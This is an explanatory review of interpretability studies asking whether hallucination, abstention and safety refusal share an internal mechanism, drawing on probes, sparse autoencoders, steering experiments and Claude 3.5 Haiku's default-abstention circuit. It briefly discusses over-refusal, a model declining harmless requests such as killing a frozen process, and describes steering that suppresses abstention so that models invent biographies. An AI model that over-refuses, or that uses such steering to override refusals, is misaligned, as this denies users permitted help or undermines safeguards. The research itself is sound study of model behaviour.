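# Do hallucination and refusal share a knowledge-boundary mechanism inside language models?

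## What are hallucination, abstention and refusal, and what would it mean for them to share a mechanism?

Large language models learn many facts from their training text, but their knowledge has gaps. When a question falls into one of these gaps, the model sometimes makes up an answer, which researchers call hallucination, and sometimes declines to answer, which they call abstention. Chat models also decline harmful requests, which is called refusal. Since 2024, several research groups have looked inside models for the mechanisms behind these behaviours. They want to know whether a single mechanism that responds to the limits of the model's knowledge determines whether it makes up an answer or says "I don't know". They also want to know whether "I don't know" and "I can't help with that" come from the same mechanism.

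### One question and its possible replies

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) replaced the title in a question about *Pride and Prejudice* with that of a novel that does not exist, giving "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" A model can reply with an author's name, stated as fact, or it can reply that it does not know the book or ask which book the user means.

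Itai and colleagues recorded all three kinds of reply to similar questions from Qwen3-4B, a small model. When they asked who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, an invented country, the model replied that Pineworth is not a real nation. After they altered its internal activity, it credited the anthem to the novelist Stephen R. Donaldson. They also asked when "the bill" on the Pledge of Allegiance was introduced, without indicating which bill. The model answered 1940 and, in its reasoning, named Senator Robert Dole, who was a teenager that year. After a different alteration, it asked the user to specify the bill.

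Whether a reply is a good one depends on what the model knows, which gives four outcomes:

| | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| **It has the knowledge** | Correct answer | Over-abstention |
| **It lacks the knowledge** | Hallucination | Abstention |

A hallucination is a fluent, confident answer that is false or that the model has no basis for, so a lucky guess counts as one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses "confabulation" instead, because "hallucination" suggests a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. Over-abstention is the opposite failure, in which the model declines a question it could have answered correctly.

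The line between the two rows is the knowledge boundary, and it is hard to draw because a model can fail to recall facts that were in its training data. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller relative of the model above, about obscure facts that its training text very probably contained, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars (Rod Steiger), and it failed on about two thirds of them. Researchers therefore have to infer the boundary from the model's behaviour. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) counted a film or a basketball player as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and excluded the cases in between. They concede that a model can guess a fact right or know facts they did not test.

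The same difficulty affects the usual measure of over-abstention, the share of answerable questions that a model declines. "Answerable" normally means that an answer exists, but a small model may well be unable to give it. In that case, the measure counts some proper abstentions as over-abstention. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, affects all four cells because a well-calibrated system could decline whenever its confidence fell below some threshold and would seldom decline wrongly.

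### Two grounds for declining

Researchers use "refusal" and "abstention" loosely. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as any refusal to answer, whether because of a problem with the question, the limits of the model's knowledge or a conflict with human values. Ferrando and colleagues use "knowledge refusal" for what others call abstention.

Abstention is declining because the model lacks the knowledge or because the question has no answer. Safety refusal is declining because fulfilling the request would be harmful or against policy. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that requests calling for one or the other can be worded almost identically. One of its templates asks how to find the phone number for some target. An invented person has no number to give, whereas a real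 private individual may well have one, and the objection is to giving it out.

Safety refusal has its own error, over-refusal, in which a model treats a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, as harmful and refuses it. Over-refusal and over-abstention can look alike in a transcript, since both leave the user without an answer the model could have given. They have different causes, at least on the surface, and training that reduces one may not reduce the other.

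Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, distinguish three kinds of question that call for abstention: those that break a formal rule, such as asking for the value of cot(−540°), those whose answer is not in the supplied text, and those that assume something false. They warn against pooling the three. This matters when comparing studies, because a result about undefined cotangents may not hold for questions about unknown novelists.

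### Three things that could be shared

For a model to say "I don't know", some internal signal has to differ between questions it can answer and questions it cannot, that signal has to lead to a decision to decline, and the decision has to be put into words. A claim that two behaviours "share a mechanism" can be true of any one of these stages and false of the others. For example, two behaviours might start from different signals but share the decision stage, or they might have separate decision stages and share only the wording.

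If hallucination and abstention share a mechanism, it is most naturally an internal signal that knowledge is missing, present in both cases. The model would abstain when the signal reaches the decision stage and make something up when the signal is too weak or doesn't reach that stage. Du and Hu describe the alternatives as missing recognition and failed routing. Hallucination may also be ordinary answering with the fact absent, with no internal mark of its own, which is how Kazei interprets the results on Qwen3-1.7B.

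Abstention and safety refusal presumably depend on different signals, because not knowing how to answer a request is different from recognizing it as harmful. The open question is whether they share a decision stage. Son and colleagues propose that a model first decides to decline, through the same process in both cases, and only in its late layers specifies whether the reason is ignorance or harm.

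### Residual stream, directions and cosines

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. In Qwen3-1.7B, the vector has 2,048 entries and passes through 28 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in these terms. Layers pass information to later layers through the stream. For example, *Talking Heads* traced features that early layers write into a small part of it and later layers read out. The values in the stream at a given point are the model's activations. Studies of declining mostly record them at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins.

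A direction is a vector in this space along which some property varies. The commonest way to find one is the difference in means. Researchers collect prompts that the model should decline and matched prompts that it should answer, average the activations x over each set, and subtract:

r = (mean of x over prompts to decline) − (mean of x over matched prompts to answer)

The matching matters because any other difference between the two sets, such as topic or length, also ends up in r. Itai and colleagues found that directions from matched pairs changed the model's behaviour more than directions from unrelated datasets did.

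Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two questions about invented novels give (3, 5) and (5, 5), with mean (4, 5). Two about real novels give (0, 1) and (2, 1), with mean (1, 1). The abstention direction is the difference between these means, (3, 4), which has length 5. If harmful requests average (6, 1) and their harmless counterparts average (2, 1), the safety direction is (4, 0), which has length 4.

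Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree, whatever their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their entries divided by the product of their lengths:

cos = (3 × 4 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53°. The cosine is relevant to whether abstention and refusal share a mechanism because it determines how far moving an activation along one direction also moves it along the other. In the example, moving an activation 4 units along the safety direction also moves it 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 units along the abstention direction, almost half the 5 units that separate real novels from invented ones.

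Real models have thousands of dimensions, and in a space that large two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle. In Qwen3-4B, which has 2,560 dimensions, Itai and colleagues put the cosine with a random direction at about 0 ± 0.02. A cosine of 0.2 is about ten times that spread, even though the corresponding angle, 78°, is close to a right angle. Papers that report similar cosines can therefore fairly describe them as either "nearly orthogonal" or "partly shared".

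### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a question is answerable. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, adds a constant and converts the result into a label: ŷ = g(Wx + b). Probes are commonly scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC). Here, that is the chance that a randomly chosen unanswerable question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Du and Hu got a mean AUROC of 0.939 from a single direction, across eleven models and two sets of possible and impossible problems in mathematics and code.

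A high probe score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a vector can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Linear probes have this limit too, although *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records a common belief that they are safer because a more complex classifier may infer features that the network does not use. In the forum post *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B told answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes), but the model abstained on 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

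Kazei describes two more ways a probe can mislead. First, it may detect a feature of the question rather than the model's state. If the hard questions are all about recent events, a probe for "the model does not know" may only be detecting a year in the prompt. Kazei therefore counts only a probe's improvement over classifiers that use features of the prompt alone. Second, a probe may detect how the reply is about to begin. When Kazei passed the direction of one such probe through the model's output layer, the ten words it most favoured were all variants of "as", because this model's abstentions nearly always begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff". That probe had detected the wording, or the decision just before it, rather than a general signal that the model does not know.

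Probes need labels chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, called a feature, each aⱼ is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant offset. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of active features. The dictionary in Kazei's study has 32,768 features, of which 50 are active at a time. Many features are interpretable. Ferrando and colleagues found some that are active mainly on names the model has learned facts about, and others that are active mainly on names it has not. These features are an example of a familiarity signal. Failing to find a feature is weaker evidence than finding one, because the dictionary may not capture everything in the activations. Kazei's accounted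 for only about half their variance, so a signal could be in the other half.

### Steering, and what each kind of sharing predicts

Steering tests whether a direction has any effect. While the model runs, researchers replace the activation x with

x' = x + αd

where d is the direction at length 1 and α is the dose, negative to subtract. In the two-number example d is (0.6, 0.8), and a dose of 5 moves the average real novel from (1, 1) to (4, 5), exactly where the invented ones lie. If the direction matters to behaviour, the model should now decline questions that it can answer. Ferrando and colleagues built on a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that safety refusal depends largely on one such direction.

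Steering experiments need controls because a large enough change to a model's activations, in any direction, can break the model. At the strongest settings Itai and colleagues tried, more than a tenth of replies at some layers collapsed into repetition or similar failures. Steering with random directions of the same length shows whether an effect depends on the particular direction. In their tests, the random directions had no systematic effect.

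The most telling version intervenes on one behaviour and measures the other, as Aaliyan does in *Two Refusals or One?*, a workshop paper on abstention and safety refusal. For that pair, the three kinds of sharing lead to different expectations:

| What is shared | Probes | Angle between directions | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal | A probe for missing knowledge also picks out harmful requests | Narrow as soon as the signal appears | Subtracting the missing-knowledge signal weakens both behaviours |
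| The decision | Probes for the grounds do not transfer; a probe for "about to decline" does | Wide for the grounds, narrow once the model settles on declining | Subtracting the decision direction weakens both; subtracting the missing-knowledge signal weakens abstention alone |
| The wording | Transfer appears only in the last layers | Narrow only there | The opening words change, and the reply may still go on to answer |

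The test for a mechanism shared by hallucination and abstention is whether one direction in the model's activations can convert each into the other. Subtracting this direction should turn an "I don't know" about *Starlight Reverie* into a made-up author, and adding it should turn made-up authors into abstentions. A probe can then measure the signal along this direction to show which step fails. If the signal is as strong before hallucinations as before abstentions, the model has detected the gap in its knowledge and the failure occurs in a later step.

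Angles between directions are the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, and they can wrongly suggest either a shared mechanism or separate ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for declining eleven kinds of request, from hate speech to incomplete requests. The cosine similarity between directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering the model along almost any of them raised refusals by a similar amount. The main difference was in how the model phrased its refusals. Kazei derived three directions for abstention alone, which were 50° to 81° apart but had much the same effect. So a wide angle does not rule out a common decision stage.

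Two directions can partly align for trivial reasons. Du and Hu compared their direction for impossible problems with the safety-refusal direction and got a mean cosine of 0.240. The mean fell to 0.087 when they measured the impossibility direction only outside the 100 dimensions in which answerable problems vary most, which carry things like topic and format.

Steering can also act only on a reply's wording. When Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B towards abstention on questions it had got wrong, nearly every reply opened like a refusal, but only about a third went on to decline. Forcing the model to begin with the same opening words, without steering its activations, made it decline about as often. Scoring only the first few words of each reply would have counted almost all the steered replies as abstentions.

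## Does a model register which names it knows, and does that decide whether it answers?

The simplest mechanism that hallucination and abstention could share is a gate controlled by an internal signal of whether the model recognises the name in a question. The gate would open for a recognised name, letting the model answer, and otherwise the model would abstain. A hallucination would happen when the gate opens for a question whose answer the model doesn't have. Most of the case for a gate comes from two studies, one of open models from Google and Meta and one of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both found internal activity that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and both changed whether a model answered by altering that activity. Later work has repeatedly confirmed that the activity separates the names, but the effect of altering it has been harder to interpret.

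### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with about 7,500 to 10,900 names of each type. They had Google's Gemma 2 models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and checked the completions against the database. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got none right, so even a famous film could be labeled unknown.

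They then ran the prompts again and read the residual stream at the last token of each name, because a name usually spans several tokens. "Michael" alone doesn't identify a person, and the model can combine it with "Jordan" only when it reaches that second token. They passed these activations through Gemma Scope, a published set of sparse autoencoders covering every layer of Gemma 2, and recorded which features were active.

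A feature's separation score is the share of known names on which it is active minus the share of unknown names on which it is active:

s_known = f_known − f_unknown

The score for unknown names, s_unknown, is the same difference with the sign reversed. If a feature is active on 80 of 100 known players and 10 of 100 unknown ones, its known-name score for players is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A feature active on every known name and no unknown ones would score 1.

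A feature that scores high on players alone could just be a feature for famous athletes, so Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four types. If the feature above scored 0.6 on films and cities but only 0.1 on songs, it would rank below a feature that scored 0.4 on all four types. They also discarded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens in ordinary text.

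In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The lowest-across-types score also rose towards the middle layers, so the most general features are there. This is roughly as expected, since the early layers are still combining the name's tokens. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

The two winning features respond to small changes in a name. The known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

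Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features only track how predictable the text is, since the words of a famous title are easy to predict from one another. On general web text, they found almost no correlation between the features' activity and the probability of the token (0.067 at most, across three models). They also tested 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature was active on 53% of the titles and the known-name feature on 6%. The difference is in the expected direction, but the unknown-name feature missed nearly half of the songs, so it could not reliably block answers about unknown names by itself.

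### Steering a chat model with features from its base model

Google trained the Gemma 2 base model only to predict text, then fine-tuned it into a chat model that follows instructions and abstains on some questions it can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues picked their features in the base model, then added the unknown-name feature's direction to the chat model's activations while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. The unaltered Gemma 2 2B chat model abstained on some of these questions, and the steered model abstained on nearly all of them, whatever the type of name. As a control, they steered with ten randomly chosen features at the same layer and strength.

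They also removed the signal by editing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-name direction. Abstentions fell sharply. This complements steering because it removes something the model already has, whereas steering may add more of the signal than the model ever produces by itself. But the change is blunt because it blocks everything that any layer writes along that direction at any token.

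Steering with the known-name feature had a much smaller effect, reducing abstentions only slightly in Gemma 2 2B. It did make the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, when it would otherwise have abstained. The effects were weaker overall in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-name feature did not reduce abstentions at all.

The features came from the base model, yet steering with them affected the chat model's abstentions. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that fine-tuning reused a signal the base model already had for recalling facts and connected it to abstention. If fine-tuning had built a new detector for unknown names, a direction found in the base model would have had no particular reason to affect abstention. The experiment directly shows only that the chat model's abstentions respond to strong steering along this direction, which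 doesn't establish that the direction drives abstention without steering.

The vector added to the activation was very large, about twice the activation's own length. Its strength changed how Gemma 2 2B replied when asked where Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, was born. Without the vector, the model answered Berlin. It abstained at strengths of 200 to 400, called Barnhorst a professional soccer player at 500, and abstained again at 600. The main experiments used strengths between 400 and 550.

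Ferrando and colleagues also studied how the features take effect. To answer a factual question, a transformer has to move facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the reply begins. It does this with attention heads, which copy information between tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, one head extracts "Clippers" and "Raptors" from the name of the basketball player Kawhi Leonard. Heads of this kind attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature to a known name reduced the heads' attention to that name, and adding the known-name feature to an unknown name increased it.

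The comparison with random features supports this link more strongly in some models than in others. The known-name feature raised average attention more than all ten random features did in both Gemma models, and more than seven of ten in Llama. The unknown-name feature lowered it more than nine of ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but more than only one of ten in Gemma 2 9B. If the link is real, the features may reduce the supply of facts about a name as well as signal that it is unfamiliar. The steering results can't separate these effects, so a model might abstain because it has registered an unfamiliar name or because no facts about it have reached the end of the prompt.

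A further experiment excluded abstentions and compared correct answers with incorrect ones. In an earlier Gemma chat model with two billion parameters, the best feature predicted errors before the answer began, with an AUROC of 0.73. The same feature is active on ordinary text about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. So the model can have some internal signal that an error is likely and answer anyway, which any account of a gate would have to explain. How well recognising a name predicts the accuracy of a particular answer is a separate question.

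### The default-abstention circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ferrando and colleagues found the signal but traced only part of its connection to the reply. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced more of it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement model that substitutes 30 million features, many of them interpretable, for the neurons that process each token, and keeps the original model's attention patterns. For one prompt at a time, they calculated how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the output, and kept only the strongest links to form an attribution graph. Each graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested by changing the corresponding activity in that model.

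Their main example is Michael Batkin, a name that Claude doesn't know. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a user's question in a chat, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. They compared the graph for this apology with the graph for the same question about Michael Jordan, which gave the following circuit:

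1. The question activates features related to sports, which favour naming a sport. Without any opposition, they would produce a guess.
2. Features that are active on any chat-format prompt activate a group of "can't answer" features, which favour an apology. Declining is therefore the default.
3. The tokens of the name, together with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features. These also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, and they strengthen the "can't answer" features.
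4. For Batkin, nothing suppresses either group. The "can't answer" features outweigh the sports features, and the model apologises.
5. For Jordan, features specific to Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The model answers "Basketball".

In this circuit, recognition removes an obstacle to answering rather than producing the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the study, accordingly describes declining as Claude's default behaviour. This is a sensible arrangement for a model to learn, because it would be hard to learn to decline each of the countless names it has never seen, but it already has features for familiar names.

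The experiments on the real model supported the main links. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed these features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. They also had to intervene at strengths well above the features' normal activity to get interesting effects, which they take to mean that the circuit is only part of the mechanism.

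These results differ from those for Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma, adding the unknown-name signal had a large effect and adding the known-name signal had a small one, whereas in Claude, adding the known-answer signal produced hallucinations and adding the unknown-name signal failed. A simple two-way gate should respond to both signals. The difference may come partly from the questions, since the main Gemma test used unknown names, on which the model already tended to abstain, while in the failed Claude test the signal had to overcome a well-known fact. Even so, the two studies support each other less closely than a summary of their findings would suggest.

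The circuit also suggests how the model can hallucinate without anyone altering it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known member of their own group, it declined. In the Karpathy case, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan, and they partly suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers strongly suppressed these "known" features, the model declined. The gate was working as usual, but recognising the name was enough to let the model answer even though it didn't have the fact.

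Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is limited. Attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly, and the diagrams simplify it further. The researchers call their cases existence proofs, meaning that the circuit operates on these prompts in this model. A few names are too few to estimate how many hallucinations come from misplaced recognition. The researchers also leave open whether the model has any deeper access to its own knowledge or simply guesses from the name what it is likely to know.

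If misplaced recognition usually caused wrong answers, they should often show signs of recognition that abstentions lack. Kazei used a sparse autoencoder to compare 402 wrong answers with 147 abstentions in Qwen3-1.7B. The features that best marked wrong answers were about topic, phrasing and the format of an attempted answer. None looked like a sign that the model had committed to answering. Abstentions had a group of features for their typical wording. Only one of these produces the opening word "As", and Kazei attributes the causal effect to that word. The ranking of the features rests on correlations. This is only weak evidence against Anthropic's circuit, because the model is different and much smaller and the autoencoder's dictionary of features is incomplete. But it gives no reason to expect the circuit to exist in every model.

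### Graded familiarity, in Polish and English

Familiarity signals are easy to find. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four models of the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Linear probes separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly in every model, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. A simpler, training-free measure of how concentrated the neurons' activity was reached 0.95 or more. The signal also differed between famous names and real but obscure ones, so it isn't just a reaction to made-up words. Yet the models declined to answer only twice in 2,520 responses about athletes, a third of which were about invented ones.

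In a follow-up study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested whether familiarity is a yes-or-no signal or a matter of degree. The dataset had 240 invented names and 1,200 real Polish names, with the real names grouped into ten bands of popularity by views of their Polish Wikipedia pages. Twelve models from four families answered one-sentence questions about the names, and a probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the results for the largest model in each family. The correlation is between the probe's score and the popularity of the real names, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

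| Model | Real versus invented names (AUROC) | Correlation with popularity | Abstentions in 1,600 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.87 | 0.09 | 779 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0 |

All four models separate real names from invented ones, although some of this could come from spelling, since a classifier that used only short sequences of letters reached 0.79. In Bielik and PLLuM, which had extra training on Polish, familiarity also rises with a name's popularity, and exposure to Polish text seems to be the reason. PLLuM-12B is Mistral NeMo with further training on Polish, which raised the correlation between familiarity and popularity from 0.10 to 0.28. The same kind of training raised it from 0.19 to 0.36 in the Llama-based PLLuM model. The signal therefore appears to reflect, at least in part, how often a name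 appeared in training, and it can vary by degrees. A gate would need a threshold between this signal and the decision to answer.

The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with a gate. Three of the four models never abstained, although they carried the familiarity signal. Gemma-4-12B did abstain, but its signal was among the least graded. It also declined to answer 52% to 64% of the time about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time about real cities. Brzezinka interprets this as caution about biographies on top of the knowledge signal. Whatever the cause, whether this model answers depends on the kind of thing the name refers to as well as on familiarity.

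Brzezinka also changed the language of the question while leaving the names alone, so that "Kim jest" became "Who is". Across four Bielik and two Gemma-4 models, probes trained in one language kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC in the other, so the signal doesn't depend on the Polish wording of the question. The names were the same strings in both languages and the probes had already seen them, which made the test easier. With new names, the Bielik models still kept 98% to 100% of their AUROC, but the Gemma-4 models kept only 74% to 93%. The result also doesn't show that a model recognises a person whose name appears in another spelling or script.

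The clearest evidence for a gate in this study comes from steering Gemma-4-12B. Brzezinka calculated the difference between the mean layer-30 activations for famous and unfamiliar athletes, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations as the model wrote its replies. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised abstentions on famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered abstentions on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model made up fluent biographies for them. A shared mechanism for hallucination and abstention should allow conversion in both directions, and neither of the founding studies produced this so cleanly. Random directions of the same length never produced an abstention, and at high strengths they reduced the output to nonsense.

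The pushes were also smaller than those in Gemma 2. By the study's formula, the push that removed all abstentions was about 13% of the activation's length, and the push that made the model abstain on every famous athlete was about 39%. But Brzezinka applied them at every token, including those in the reply, and measured the direction and its effects on the same athletes, 42 in each group.

Brzezinka also compared familiarity with abstention without steering the model. Among famous athletes, Gemma-4-12B abstained mostly on those with the lowest familiarity, and familiarity predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.96. Among obscure and invented athletes, familiarity barely predicted abstention (about 0.6), whereas activity in the late layers predicted it very well (0.96 to 0.98). Low familiarity therefore partly explains why the model declines to answer about a famous name, but once a name is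 unfamiliar, something else seems to determine whether the model declines or invents an answer.

Steering with a similar direction failed in an older and smaller Gemma model. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that a probe on Gemma 2 2B's chat model perfectly separated questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from questions about real ones. But steering with the difference in mean activations between the two sets made the model abstain less. They also amplified a feature that is active on unrecognised names, by up to 50 times, and the model still didn't abstain more. That feature was at layer 22, much later than the one Ferrando and colleagues used. Galeone and colleagues think their difference in means reflected differences in prompt structure. Brzezinka's direction may have worked because the questions about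 athletes were identical except for the name.

Galeone and colleagues put most weight on a different result, a cosine of only 0.12 between a direction for detecting invented names and a direction for declining. This number tells us less than it seems to. They built both directions from lists of words that open a reply, as the average output vector for cautious or declining words minus the average for confident or compliant ones. The lists overlap. "I" counts towards both directions, "The" counts against both, and "It" counts towards one and against the other. If the vectors for different words were equally long and at right angles, the overlap alone would give

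cos = (0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05) / (0.632 × 0.707) ≈ 0.11

The reported cosine could therefore come almost entirely from the choice of words. This would also explain why it was the same before and after instruction tuning, which Galeone and colleagues take as evidence that the gap between detection and control comes from pretraining. They also compared the declining direction with their difference in means and got a cosine of −0.06, which is close to chance, but they suspect that direction captures the wrong thing. Both cosines are therefore weaker evidence than the failed steering.

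### Whether the signal matters at its natural strength

All these steering results share a weakness, because a large push can change behaviour through parts of the model that the signal never affects in normal use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had published for Gemma 2 2B. They first reproduced the original effect. Steering with the unknown-name feature raised abstentions on 400 questions from 33% to 79%. The original scoring method, which searches replies for typical phrases, would have given 92% instead of 79%, so part of the near-100% result came from the scoring.

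They then compared the steered value with the feature's normal activity. On questions about unknown names, the feature's median value at the last token of the name was 4.8, and its maximum was 31.7. The published steering raised it to about 118. When they set the feature to 15.5, near the top of its usual range, abstentions rose from 37% to 38.5%, which could be chance. Setting it to 118 at this one token only raised abstentions to 49%. So almost all of the effect appeared at values the feature never reached on any of the test questions.

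The known-name feature did no better in a test that used two names for the same thing, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, the model's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when the question used the common name instead of the rare one. Che and Li recovered nearly all of this advantage by copying the whole activation vector at the name's last token from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt. Copying only the known-name feature's value recovered none of it, so this feature did not carry the information that helped the model.

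Their main test swaps the signal's value between matched questions about known and unknown names. To install the signal, they copy its value from a question about an unknown name into one about a known name and check whether the model starts to abstain. To remove it, they do the reverse. They express both results as a share of the natural gap, which is how much more often the model abstains on unknown names than on known ones. They ran the test on the two published features and on the difference in means between known and unknown names, which doesn't depend on a sparse autoencoder.

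| Signal | Natural gap (percentage points) | Share of the gap that installing creates | Share of the gap that removing eliminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown-name feature | 27.7 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B, known-name feature | 27.7 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, difference in means | 27.7 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, difference in means | 44.8 | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the four single-feature results is clearly different from zero, but the method can detect effects of natural size. In the same Gemma model, refusals rose by 29 points when Che and Li took a direction for obeying an instruction to refuse and set it to its normal value.

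The difference in means has a much larger effect, which suggests that familiarity affects abstention and that the published features capture only a little of it. In Llama, setting this signal to its value for an unknown name raised abstentions on known names by about 40 points, while keeping it within the range the model itself produces. This is the best evidence so far that registering an unfamiliar name can make a model abstain. But removing the same signal from questions about unknown names lowered abstentions by only about 3 points. This is probably because the information also reaches the decision by other routes, such as other tokens, or because later layers compensate for its loss.

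Gemma shows the reverse. Removing the signal eliminated about 17 of the 28 points, but installing it created only about 7. Abstention in this model depends on familiarity at the last token of the name, but it also requires something else.

If one signal at the name's last token decided whether the model answers, both shares would be close to 1. Che and Li found such a case in a different task, choosing a verb that matches its subject. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, a set of 147 features that track whether the subject is singular or plural scored 0.95 on both tests. No familiarity signal they tested came close to 0.95 on both.

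## Does recognising a name tell a model whether its answer will be right?

Even a gate that responded perfectly to familiarity would let some wrong answers through. Claude recognised Andrej Karpathy's name and still named a paper that he did not write. Familiarity is whether the model learned facts about a name in training, recall is whether it retrieves what the question asks for, and correctness is whether its answer is true.

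When a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Honolulu", the name is familiar, the model has recalled the birthplace, and the answer is correct. If it answers "Chicago", the name is familiar and the model has recalled something it learned about Obama, but not his birthplace. If it answers that Brenda Johnston, an unknown person, was born in Portland, the name is unfamiliar and the model has recalled nothing about her. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the Chicago and Portland examples in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* A model can also recall its training text exactly and still be wrong because the text was mistaken or is now out of date.

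There is less reason to expect an internal signal for correctness than for abstention. As Kazei points out, the model itself determines whether it abstains, so its activations must encode that outcome by the time the reply begins. Correctness also depends on facts about the world, and the model's activations need not encode whether the answer is right.

### What the question alone gives away

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues argued in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that language models can largely predict whether they know the answer to a question. Other researchers then trained probes to predict whether an answer would be right, and often reported accuracies of 80% to 90%. Later work required stronger evidence, because a classifier that sees only the question, with no access to the model, can also do well.

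In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) list several ways a classifier can predict a model's errors from the question alone. If the model is good at science and bad at history, the classifier can use the topic. If some questions offer two options, a guess is right half the time, so the classifier can learn to predict success on those. Faulty answer keys can also create a shortcut. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers are marked as hallucinations, and the classifier learns to predict "errors" on questions of that type.

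Seo and colleagues estimate what the model's own state contributes by subtraction:

contribution of the model's state ≈ score using the activations − score using only information about the question

This assumes that the two contributions add up. If the wording of a question and the model's activations both indicate that the topic is obscure, the subtraction attributes that information to the question, even if the model uses it. A probe that beats a question-only classifier therefore detects something specific to the model, but one that only matches the classifier could still be detecting a signal that the model uses.

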